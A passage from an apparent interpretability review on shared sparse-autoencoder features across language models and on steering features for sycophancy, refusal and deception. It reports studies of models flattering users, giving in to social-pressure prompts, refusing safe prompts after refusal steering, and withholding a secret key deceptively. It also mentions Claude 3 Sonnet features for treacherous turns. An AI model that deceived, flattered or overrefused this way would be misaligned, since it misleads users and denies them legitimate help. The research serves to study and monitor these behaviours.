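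The researchers scored each of the 6,144 features by how evenly its firing was spread over the three models, from 0 (one model only) to 1 (all three equally). A feature that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The scores peaked at 1, with more than 1,000 features, and again at about 0.6. Few features scored below 0.2.

A feature can fire equally often in two models but on different images. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also counted how often a feature fired in all three models on the same image patch. These joint firings made up 27% of the firings in DinoV2, 33% in ViT and 34% in SigLIP. The share was between 50% and 80% for the hundred or so features that mattered most to the reconstruction. Features that fired only in DinoV2 tended to track perspective, such as lines that converge on a vanishing point.

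As a check, they trained an ordinary SAE on each model and paired its features one-to-one with those of the universal dictionary. At a cosine similarity above 0.5, 38% of the universal features had a counterpart for ViT, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP, while random directions had none. The researchers conclude that joint training finds shared features that separate training misses. Joint training might also create features that no model would have shown by itself. Some mismatch was likely anyway, since two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds also differ in their features.

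### SharedSAE

In *SharedSAE*, Daniil Ognev and four colleagues trained a shared dictionary on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 features, 128 of them active at a time, and they trained it on activations taken about 85% of the way through each model.

These models split text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers adapted a procedure from Jiralerspong and Bricken that walks through all the token sequences in parallel. Where the tokens differ, it extends whichever model's stretch of text is shortest until all four stretches spell the same thing, then takes each model's activation vector at the last token of its stretch. In the example, the second model's vector is taken at "9", after it has processed the whole number. About 93% of the aligned positions needed only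 one token from each model. The procedure failed on nine of about 11,500 passages, mostly in scripts such as Khmer.

The four models then vote on which features fire. Each encoder produces a list of scores $a_m$, and the dictionary keeps the features with the highest total after dividing each list by its length:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right).$$

An invented example with two models, three features and k = 2 shows why the division matters.

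| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's scores | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B's scores | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| A's scores divided by their length, 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B's scores divided by their length, 500 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total vote | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The vote keeps features 1 and 3. Adding the raw scores would have kept features 1 and 2, because model B's scores are so much larger that model A's would not have affected the choice. Typical activation sizes in the four real models differ by a factor of about a thousand, and in a trial without the division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote. The division affects only the choice of features, and each model then uses its own original scores to rebuild its vector.

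In the example, model A's scores alone would select features 1 and 3, and model B's would select 1 and 2. To make the dictionary usable with a single model, the researchers used one randomly chosen model's scores to select the features for all four models in half of the training steps. The two main parts of the loss train each decoder to rebuild its model's vector from that model's own scores and, after rescaling, from every other model's scores.

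They compared the result with separate SAEs, with a Universal SAE, and with SPARC, a shared dictionary that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues published in 2026. SPARC also chooses features using all the models together, but it discards the size of the activation vectors and never chooses features from one model alone during training. In the table, features are chosen separately for each model. The correlation is between two models' activations of the same feature. For separate SAEs, it is between each feature and its best match in the other dictionary.

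| Dictionary | Variance explained | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.00 |

SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs, and its features correlate 1.8 times as strongly between models as the separate SAEs' matched features do. The correlations for the Universal SAE and SPARC come from versions with less training than the ones whose variance is shown. When the 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four, compared with about 3 by chance. Two separate SAEs trained on Qwen3-1.7B from different seeds had a median correlation of 0.77 between their best-matched features. The shared dictionary's features therefore correlate across four different models about as strongly as best-matched features do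 between two ordinary dictionaries for a single model.

One shared dictionary fits the activity of all four models almost as well as each model's own dictionary does. If a feature of one model has no match in another model's SAE, the second model may therefore still support that feature.

#### Meaning and effect

For 90 features, the researchers wrote a separate description from each model's most active texts before comparing the four descriptions. For 88 of the features, the descriptions agreed completely. The researchers had picked these features partly because their activations correlated across models, so the figure doesn't apply to a typical feature. In a sample chosen by firing frequency, about 11% of description-model pairs passed a threshold for clarity, roughly the same share as for separate SAEs.

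The effect test gave weaker results. The researchers strengthened the same feature in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0 for mismatched features. This is probably an underestimate because the same word in two languages doesn't count as a match. For example, a feature for rock layers raised "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen. In a steering trial with 12 features, the rock-layer feature moved all four models towards its topic. Features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, steered none of them.

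One search found features close to safety-relevant ones. The researchers took 13 families of concepts from earlier interpretability work, including that of Templeton and colleagues, and wrote eight pairs of texts for each family, with the concept present in only one text of each pair. A feature qualified only if it separated the pairs in all four models and its most active texts also showed the concept. Most candidates failed, but the researchers describe six that qualified, which cover praise, hedged statements, hypothetical clauses, programming, commands and general negativity.

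The texts about moral wrongdoing and the texts about distress both led to the negativity feature. It is most active on words such as "terrible", "harsh" and "grotesque", including in a sentence about the afflictions of cancer, so it doesn't distinguish wrongdoing from misfortune. The training text was educational web pages, which may contain too few lies and threats for a narrower feature to form.

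#### Adding models to a frozen dictionary

A fixed dictionary would be most useful if later models could be added to it. To add one, the researchers freeze everything they have trained and fit only a new encoder and decoder for the new model, using the features that the original models activate on the same text. The existing feature descriptions then apply to the new model. When the researchers held out each of the four models in turn and added it to a dictionary trained on the other three, the dictionary explained 98% as much of the model's variance as its own separate SAE did.

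| Model attached later | Share of its separate SAE's variance explained |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, with a partly different architecture | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 101% |

Qwen3.5-2B reached only 43% when it had no practice at choosing features alone.

All of these models, including those in the appendices, have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the researchers list larger models as untested. The results show that models of this size can share a dictionary even when they differ in developer, tokenizer or architecture, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of model size. A simple test would be to attach larger and larger members of one family to a dictionary trained at the 1B size and then frozen. If larger models mostly add new features, the attached dictionary should fall further behind each model's own SAE as size increases.

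### Can the loss manufacture shared features?

A loss that rewards shared features may produce them even when the models have nothing in common. Much of SPARC's agreement between models came from selecting features jointly, which makes a feature available to all the models at the same moment. With joint selection, SPARC's features had a median correlation of 0.94 between the four models, higher than SharedSAE's 0.90. With separate selection for each model, SPARC's median fell to zero and SharedSAE's only to 0.79.

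The zero somewhat overstates SPARC's failure. With its features selected independently, Gemma used only 7,719 of SPARC's features, while OLMo used 31,097, so most comparisons involved features that rarely fired. On the features Gemma used, its correlations with the other models were between 0.74 and 0.77.

Solo choice is a better test than the joint vote, but the objection still partly applies. In half of SharedSAE's training steps, the features chosen by one model had to serve the others, so the loss also rewards solo choices that suit all the models. In a smaller run, the researchers removed the requirement that each decoder rebuild its model from the other models' scores. The number of a typical feature's 50 strongest positions in the text that coincided in all four models fell from 20 to 10, against essentially none by chance. The reward therefore accounted for about half of the agreement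 on this measure, although the joint vote remained in place.

Other evidence is less directly tied to the training loss. Descriptions written for one model mostly fit the others, although training never used descriptions. The median correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which the dictionary was not trained on. Decoder directions were also modestly similar across models, with an SVCCA of 0.34 compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

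Adding a model to a frozen dictionary also helps, because the added model can't have influenced which features exist. But its encoder learns to reproduce the original models' feature activations, and an encoder can learn to detect anything that is easy to read from a model's activations. For example, a model with no "apology" feature of its own might have features for regret and courtesy, and its encoder could combine the two to fire on the same tokens as another model's apology feature. So a shared feature shows that both models carry the information in readable form, but not that each model would produce the feature in a dictionary of its own. Readable information may be enough for a monitor.

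A useful control would be to train a shared dictionary on a normal model and a copy of it with random weights. Any agreement between the two would come from the text and the training method.

### Moving a small model's SAE into a larger one

The maps that Chen and colleagues learned between models of one family give two models a common dictionary without joint training. The route they used, down to the smaller model's space, through its SAE and back up, reduces to a single new SAE for the larger model. If $w_i$ is a feature's encoder vector and $d_i$ its decoder direction in the small model, the versions for the large model are

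$$w_i' = P_{\downarrow}\, w_i, \qquad d_i' = d_i\, P_{\uparrow},$$

where $P_{\downarrow}$ and $P_{\uparrow}$ are the matrices of the two maps. Every feature of the small model thus gets a counterpart in the large one automatically, and the question is whether the counterpart does the same job.

Chen and colleagues measured how much information the maps lose by sending each model's activations to the other model's space and back. The small model's prediction loss rose by less than 1% in all three pairs they tested, which is unsurprising because a larger space has room for everything in a smaller one. The large model's loss rose by 1.4% for GPT-2 medium, 4.7% for Pythia-160m and 13% for Gemma 2 9B. The larger Gemma model evidently uses information that is lost when its activations are mapped to the smaller model's space.

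Chen and colleagues found that features for structure transfer more consistently than features for meaning. They based this on a measure that combines the activation and effect tests. On each token, they multiplied the feature's activation by its direct contribution to the score of the word that actually came next, then correlated these products between the original feature and its transferred version.

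Chen and colleagues also transferred three features with known functions from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two were entropy features, which fire strongly but write mostly to directions with little direct influence on the next word, and both kept this property. The third affects how much a later part of the model attends to the start of the text. It kept that function after the transfer but also had the opposite effect elsewhere, which they found "somewhat mysterious". Three features are too few to support a general rule.

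Rare concepts may transfer worst. Transferred steering vectors tended to work better for more common languages, and vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages. Chen and colleagues trained the maps on general web text, where a model's own lies to a user would be rare or absent. A map for safety-relevant features would probably need training text that includes examples of them.

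*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives each of four models a pair of adapters that translate its activations into a common space and back, and trains one SAE with 32,768 features on the activations in that space. For 590 candidate features, the researchers compared the lists of inputs on which each feature was most active in different models. The median overlap was 0.57 as a fraction of all the inputs on either list, so two lists of equal length would share about 73% of their entries. The features they describe in words come from the group with the highest overlap, and they say these are not a random sample.

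### Features that only one model has

A method biased towards shared features is a poor way to look for missing ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore changed the crosscoder so that it reserves one block of features for model A, one for model B, and the rest for both. Each model's decoder can use only its own block and the shared one, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A_{\text{A-only + shared}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B_{\text{B-only + shared}} \rVert^2,$$

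plus a term that revives dead features. An exclusive feature no longer competes with features that serve both models. On the artificial data, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. The researchers accept this for safety work, where missing a feature costs more than checking a spurious one.

First they tested whether the shared block aligned the features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They took a steering vector for sycophancy that another method had found in Llama and picked out the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it. They then averaged the same features' directions in Qwen, giving the closest ones the most weight. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made it flatter users much as the original vector did in Llama. None of the 131,072 features had a cosine above 0.38 with the sycophancy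 vector in Llama, so the transfer relied on a combination of features. This is the most direct evidence here that a safety-relevant concept can transfer between model families, though the two models are the same size.

The exclusive blocks contained several value-laden features.

| Feature | Model | When strengthened | When weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B | Propaganda-like answers | A more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square, which the model normally refuses to discuss |
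| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Assertions of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts to reproduce protected text, but mostly invents it |

There were also narrower Qwen features for the sovereignty of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong and China's lending to other countries. The copyright feature came from a comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but this is only a partly independent replication because the model inherits much from Qwen. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but not the copyright one.

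To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they learned a linear map between the two models without using the crosscoder and translated the feature's direction into the other model. They then steered both models, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the resulting behaviour was. Every feature in the table got the maximum exclusivity score, but the score depends on the quality of the map. If rare concepts transfer badly, as Chen and colleagues' language results suggest, a rare feature could look exclusive only because the map was trained on few examples of it.

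Most features in the exclusive blocks did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and then running steering tests. The features found also varied across three runs that differed only in their random seed. All three found the broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but only two found American exceptionalism, and the narrower Chinese political features were just as unreliable.

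The researchers stress that exclusivity here applies to the representation. They claim that Llama has no single direction that does what Qwen's feature does, though Llama may well have learned what the Chinese Communist Party's positions are.

GPT-OSS-20B and the 8B DeepSeek model are the only pair in these experiments that differ much in size, and they also come from different developers. The copyright feature could therefore come from OpenAI's training choices just as easily as from the model's larger size. Llama and Qwen differ in value-laden features even though they are the same size, so a comparison across sizes has to stay within one model family. Otherwise, the effects of a developer's choices may look like effects of scale.

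## Whether safety features steer alike in smaller and larger models

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) compares sycophancy steering in three Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion, 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. It tests the effects of strengthening and weakening one chosen sycophancy feature in each model. All three are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and all three dictionaries come from Qwen-Scope.

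### Choosing one sycophancy feature per model

For each Qwen model, a separate language model wrote 1,750 requests in which pleasing the user conflicts with good judgment. The requests fall into seven equal groups: bad plans, emotional validation, false factual premises, faulty reasoning, questionable actions, biased judgments and harmful requests. The researchers instructed each model to answer every request twice, once sycophantically and once independently. They chose the feature using 200 pairs of answers from each group, 1,400 in all, and kept the other 350 requests for steering tests.

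To score a feature on an answer, they took the first 128 tokens and averaged the feature's five highest activations, so that long answers wouldn't score higher just for being long. They then averaged the difference between the two answers' scores over all the pairs:

$$\overline{\Delta}_j = \frac{1}{1400}\sum_{i=1}^{1400}\Big[s_j(\text{sycophantic answer}_i) - s_j(\text{independent answer}_i)\Big].$$

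The feature $j$ with the largest average became that model's sycophancy feature.

A large average can come from a few pairs. A feature that scores 40 points higher on the sycophantic answer in a tenth of the pairs, and the same on both answers in the rest, has an average difference of 4 points. It would be chosen over a feature that scores 3 points higher in every pair, although the first feature fails to separate the answers in nine pairs out of ten. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured coverage, the share of pairs in which the chosen feature was among the 50 whose scores rose most. Coverage was 47.7% in the 2B model and 78.0% in the 35B model. The 35B model had the highest coverage in all seven groups, although coverage for false premises didn't rise with every increase in model size. The researchers measured coverage on the same pairs they had used to choose the features, so it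 would probably be somewhat lower on new pairs.

Coverage could have risen because larger models represent sycophancy more uniformly, or because each model wrote its own answers. If the 35B model is better at following the instruction to flatter, its sycophantic answers will be more alike, and a single feature will pick out more of them. Testing all three models on the same set of answers, written by none of them, would remove this difference.

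The 9B model's dictionary has 65,536 features, twice as many as each of the other two. Its sycophancy feature therefore has to outrank more features to reach the top 50, and some of those may be narrower versions of the same concept. The 2B and 35B models are the better pair for isolating the effect of model size, because both have dictionaries of 32,768 features and activation vectors of 2,048 numbers. However, the 35B model is a mixture of experts, and its full name, 35B-A3B, indicates that it uses about 3 billion parameters on each token. It has about 17 times as many parameters as the 2B model in total, but uses only about 1.5 times as many at one time.

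### Strengthening and weakening the feature

For the steering test, the researchers first had each model answer the 350 held-out requests without steering. Half of the requests ended with a plea for the model to take the user's side. The researchers used the independent answers to test strengthening the feature and the sycophantic ones to test weakening it, leaving out answers that were repetitive or unclear. If steering made an answer repetitive or unclear, they did not count it as a success.

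In the 2B model, adding three times the decoder direction turned 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic (87.7%), and subtracting the same amount turned 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent (57.4%). The margins of error are roughly 5 and 7 percentage points, so the gap between the two rates is too large to be explained by sampling error. The effect was weaker in the 9B model, but strengthening the feature still turned more than half of the independent answers sycophantic without making them repetitive. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the 35B model.

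In all three models, strengthening the chosen feature makes answers more sycophantic, and inducing sycophancy is easier than removing it. The difference may be because a model has several ways to produce a flattering answer, so strengthening one may be enough to cause flattery, but weakening one leaves the others in place.

Effect sizes are harder to compare because the researchers multiplied each decoder direction by a raw number, and the useful range differs between models. They tested strengths up to 4 in the 2B model, 20 in the 9B and 3 in the 35B. A weaker effect in the 9B model at the same strength could mean that it is harder to steer or only that its activation vectors are longer.

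These results also don't show that the three features are the same, or that a feature found in a small model has a counterpart in a larger one. The chosen features are number 28,758 in layer 15 of the 2B model, number 61,718 in layer 19 of the 9B and number 2,362 in layer 27 of the 35B. Wang and colleagues did not run the three models on the same text to see whether these features fire together. One might track praise, another agreement with false claims, and the third a warm tone, and all three could still make answers more sycophantic. The study does show that one selection procedure finds a working feature at each size, which is useful to anyone who has to find a feature for each new model.

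#### Sycophancy may not be a single concept

The procedure could select different features because sycophancy covers several behaviours. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates factual sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false claim, from opinion sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's views. The researchers extracted a steering vector for each from Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, without using SAEs. In Gemma, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and either one could steer both behaviours about equally well. In Llama, the vectors were much less interchangeable:

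| Behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B | Change in rate with its own vector | Change in rate with the other vector |
|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | 22 points | 11 points |
| Opinion sycophancy | 59 points | 19 points |

These models come from different developers, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. But if models in the same family can also differ this way, a feature chosen from a mixture of seven kinds of conflict could represent the whole mixture in one model and only one part of it in another.

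Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, selected many features instead of one. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each answer in steps, three towards more sycophancy and three towards less, which gave seven versions. They kept only the features whose average activation never fell as the answers moved away from neutral in one of the two directions. A feature that responds to an accidental property of the flattering answers is less likely to pass this test than one that tracks how flattering they are.

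The features that passed had surprising automatic labels, including "grandiose claims of power or authority, especially in roleplay contexts" and "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages". One was labeled as marking list structure in German and Russian, a description the researchers judged inadequate. Searching the dictionary's labels for "sycophancy" would have missed these features. Bohacek and colleagues worked with one model and one layer, but their selection rule could be applied to models of any size.

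### Training with the feature switched on

Steering affects a model only while it is applied. To change what a model learns, Wang and colleagues also added the sycophancy feature's direction to its activations during training and removed it afterwards. They trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. One copy received only this training (ordinary fine-tuning), and others also received the direction, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a dose β.

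One might expect a positive dose to make the model more sycophantic, but it did the opposite. The explanation is that the added direction already does part of the work of producing sycophantic answers, so the model's own weights have less left to learn. The researchers illustrate this with a one-dimensional model. Let $a$ be the model's own contribution along the direction, $a_0$ its value before training, and $a^{\dagger}$ the value that fits the training answers. Training balances the fit, with weight $w$, against resistance to change, with weight $\rho$, and arrives at

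$$a^{*}_{\beta} = \frac{w\,(a^{\dagger} - \beta) + \rho\, a_0}{w + \rho}.$$

With the invented values $a_0 = 2$, $a^{\dagger} = 10$, $w = 3$ and $\rho = 1$, ordinary training ends at (30 + 2) / 4 = 8. A dose of +4 during training gives (18 + 2) / 4 = 5, so once the dose is removed, the model is less sycophantic than it would have been after ordinary training. A dose of −4 gives (42 + 2) / 4 = 11, because training has to offset the push against the target.

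The trained models behaved as this predicts at modest doses. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 35B model gave 345 sycophantic answers out of 400 on a new set of requests, compared with 131 with a dose of +5. Modest negative doses made all three models more sycophantic.

To check whether the feature itself mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with three randomly chosen features per model. For each feature, they subtracted the sycophancy rate after a positive dose from the rate after a negative dose of the same size, and averaged the difference over doses of 1, 2 and 5. A feature that controls sycophancy as predicted should have a large positive average difference.

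| Model | Gap for the sycophancy feature (points) | Gaps for three random features (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 36.8 | 1.2, 0.5, −5.8 |
| 9B | 6.5 | 0.8, −1.1, 0.2 |
| 35B-A3B | 41.0 | −6.0, 15.0, −14.5 |

The sycophancy feature beat the random features in every model, which is good evidence that the procedure picks something specific. But the random features had noticeable effects in the 35B model, and at higher steering strengths some of them reduced sycophancy as much as the chosen feature or more. Steering strongly in almost any direction can change a model's behaviour, and a random direction that disrupts learning will also reduce how much sycophancy the model picks up. Showing that a feature works in a large model therefore requires random controls in that same model at every strength.

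The sign of the effect can be compared between the models but its size can't, so the 9B model's small gap doesn't mean that its feature is weak. A dose of 5 may be tiny relative to the 9B model's activation vectors, since the researchers tested it with doses of up to 400, against 50 for the 2B model. The three models also had different learning rates, and the 2B model trained for twice as many passes over the data.

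### Refusal didn't follow sycophancy

Wang and colleagues tested whether making a model less sycophantic also makes it refuse more harmful requests. They used 296 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, with the added direction removed. In the 2B model, a dose of +5 lowered the sycophancy rate by 43 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but also lowered the refusal rate by 7.1 points. At a dose of +40, the 9B model became less sycophantic and refused slightly less often. The 35B model refused 242 requests instead of 237, while its sycophancy rate fell by 53.5 points. Random features sometimes raised refusal as much as the sycophancy feature did.

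This happened even though one in seven of the pairs used for each feature compared complying with a harmful request to not complying. If sycophancy and harmful compliance shared a single representation, these data should have favoured a feature that affects both.

The researchers then added a sentence of social pressure to each request, such as a claim that a refusal would feel like a betrayal. For this test they mostly used larger doses: +10, +80 and +30.

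| Model | Training | Refused, plain request | Refused, with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None (base model) | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | With positive dose | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | None (base model) | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | With positive dose | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B-A3B | None (base model) | 88.9% | 91.9% |
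| 35B-A3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| 35B-A3B | With positive dose | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Training on sycophantic answers made all three models more likely to give in to pressure. Steering with the positive dose reversed much of this effect, and in the 35B model it restored about 95% of the lost refusals.

This result is tentative because the pressure comparison has no random features as controls, and the +30 dose is outside the range in which the researchers saw no obvious decline in the 35B model's answers, although few of its answers on the sycophancy test were repetitive or unclear. The untrained models also refused more often under pressure than without it. Phrases such as "do not refuse" may have helped them recognize that the request was harmful, in which case the test measures sensitivity to suspicious wording as well as resistance to pressure.

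The 2B model's results also depend heavily on the dose. Its refusal rate on plain requests fell at a dose of +5, but at +10 it was 33.8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who tested only the +10 dose would have concluded that reducing sycophancy makes a small model much safer. The researchers describe their later recipes as exploratory.

### Features for refusal

Several researchers have looked directly for features that control refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) searched a dictionary of 24,576 features from Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped candidates from this list to a high value and tested them on 250 questions from WildGuard, a collection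 of safe and unsafe prompts. Feature 22,373 increased refusals most. They repeated the experiment in less detail on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Knowledge test (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
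| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |

In both models, strengthening one feature increased refusals of unsafe prompts, but it also increased refusals of safe ones and worsened answers elsewhere. The researchers found no refusals of test questions in Phi-3 Mini, so refusals didn't cause the loss of accuracy. Strengthening a philosophy feature sometimes damaged accuracy even more and once led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The side effects therefore seem to come from this way of steering and not from refusal in particular. A system prompt asking Phi-3 Mini to consider safety raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 69.5% and left its test scores almost unchanged.

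Phi-3 Mini and Llama differ in developer as well as size, and O'Brien and colleagues clamped the features to different values. He and colleagues tested refusal features within one family, using the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7B and 4B. In each model, they chose one feature that fired often and strongly during a refusal to explain how to hack into a computer, and added its decoder direction to the activations. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused.

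| Prompts | 1.7B, unsteered | 1.7B, steered | 4B, unsteered | 4B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 59.5% | 76.0% | 68.5% | 95.0% |
| XSTest, safe | 4.4% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 51.6% |
| WildGuard, unsafe | 26.3% | 40.1% | 40.5% | 54.9% |
| WildGuard, safe | 4.3% | 18.3% | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| Mixed set, unsafe | 41.7% | 66.7% | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| Mixed set, safe | 0.9% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 28.5% |

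Steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 14 to 25 points in the 1.7B model and by 14 to 27 points in the 4B model. Refusals of safe prompts rose much more in the 4B model, especially on XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The larger model's feature therefore seems less selective. But He and colleagues used raw steering strengths, so they might have steered the 4B model more strongly. If so, weaker steering might separate safe from unsafe prompts as well in the 4B model as in the 1.7B model.

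Another problem is that they count any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal, so a feature for apologising could score well without making the model withhold anything. Steering with a random feature brought refusals close to zero, even on unsafe prompts. The model may have complied, or the steering may have broken its answers so badly that no apology appeared. Wang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by having another model check whether an answer gave usable help and by counting broken answers separately.

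### Whether a feature is needed

All of these experiments test whether adding a feature can produce a behaviour. To test whether the model needs the feature, researchers instead delete it and see what gets worse. A feature would be a more reliable basis for a monitor if the model needed it.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports this test for features that respond to one particular token. These features are a convenient starting point because there is little doubt about what they represent. The researchers switched the feature off, let the rest of the model run, and measured how much that token's score fell. They compared the drop with the effect of deleting random features with similar activations. They also measured how often the token kept roughly the same rank among the model's candidates at the same layer, which suggests that other features make up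 for the loss.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Tokens that kept their rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison between sizes because both models use the same tokenizer, the same family of SAEs and dictionaries of 16,384 features. Deleting single-token features had a significant effect in every layer of both models, so the larger model depended on them at least as consistently as the smaller one. These features made up 0.14% of the dictionary in the 9B model, compared with 0.47% in the smaller model.

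The two rows for Gemma 3 1B show that the choice of SAE can change the result for the same language model. Deletion had a significant effect in 9 layers with Gemma Scope and in 18 with a different family of SAEs. To find out why, the researchers compared SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. When they matched features by token, BatchTopK features mattered more than Gemma Scope's, which use JumpReLU. When they changed only the activation function, JumpReLU features mattered more than TopK ones. They suspect that other parts of the training recipe explain the difference between families, and they recommend repeating the deletion test whenever the SAE family changes.

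The effect of a feature also depends on its layer. Deleting a feature in a late layer lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as deleting one in an early layer, but deletions in early layers disrupted more of the later layers. Comparing a small model steered in a middle layer with a large one steered near the end could therefore make an effect of depth look like an effect of size.

None of these features concern safety. The researchers argue that if causal roles vary this much for the simplest features, they probably vary at least as much for more complex ones, but they present this as a reason for caution and have not demonstrated it. A safety concept might be easier to lose than a token because it may have fewer backups, or harder because it may be spread over many features.

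### Deception and power-seeking

The available experiments on steering deception features do not test how the effect depends on model size. In the Secret Hitler experiments described earlier, steering more than 100 features in a 70B Llama model almost never changed whether it lied, and the steering test did not include a smaller model.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) defines deception features by their effects instead of their labels. Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. The researchers gave a model prompts involving a secret key and counted an answer as deceptive if it didn't reveal the key. When an answer was honest, they strengthened a feature by five times its activation, and when it was deceptive, they weakened the feature by the same amount. If the answer flipped, they classified the feature as a deception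 feature. They found 112 of these over several prompts.

This method avoids misleading labels, but it can admit features that have little to do with deception. If the prompt asks the model to keep a key secret, for instance, withholding it might be ordinary obedience. Features could also qualify by chance. If strong steering flips the answer by accident in 1% of trials, testing 1,000 features on ten prompts each would admit about 96 this way. Requiring a feature to flip answers on new prompts, and to do so more often than random features, would remove most of these.

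A feature that steers well may also be a poor detector. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of finding a direction for deception in Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which used SAEs. Logistic regression, which learns a boundary between deceptive and honest examples, gave the better detector, while subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one gave the better steering vector. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed, partly because of the data. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection.

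The gap between the two methods may depend on model size. Bajwa and Poesio cite work by Marks and Tegmark on telling true statements from false ones, in which the difference of averages did worse than logistic regression in a 7B Llama 2 model but about as well at 13B and 70B. Although that result concerns truth rather than a model's own deception, it suggests that a method tuned on a small model may not be the best choice for a large one.

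There is even less evidence about power-seeking features. Claude 3 Sonnet's features for biding time and treacherous turns come from one dictionary of one model. The closest steering experiment, in *Less is Enough* (2026), reports sycophancy and survival-instinct scores under feature steering, but it compares models trained on different synthetic data sets, not models of different sizes. For most of the data sets, stronger steering improved the results up to a point and then made them worse.

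A brief search found no study that tests the effect of the same deception or power-seeking feature in several sizes of one model family, though one may exist. The studies above either select a feature separately for each model or test only one model.

### An experiment that would follow one feature

Gemma Scope 2 already provides the SAEs for such an experiment on the five Gemma 3 models. The experiment could study deception, for example.

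Researchers would first write one set of paired transcripts for all the models, with the two transcripts in each pair differing only in whether the answer is true. They would then use half of the transcripts to choose a feature in the 4B model by comparing each feature's activation on false and true answers.

They would then run the other models on the same text and find the feature in each that correlates most strongly with the chosen one. They would also repeat the original selection procedure in every model. If both methods lead to the same feature in the 27B model, that is much stronger evidence of recurrence than either result alone. If they lead to different features, the experiment would have found a working feature at every size but not a shared one, which remains possible in the sycophancy study.

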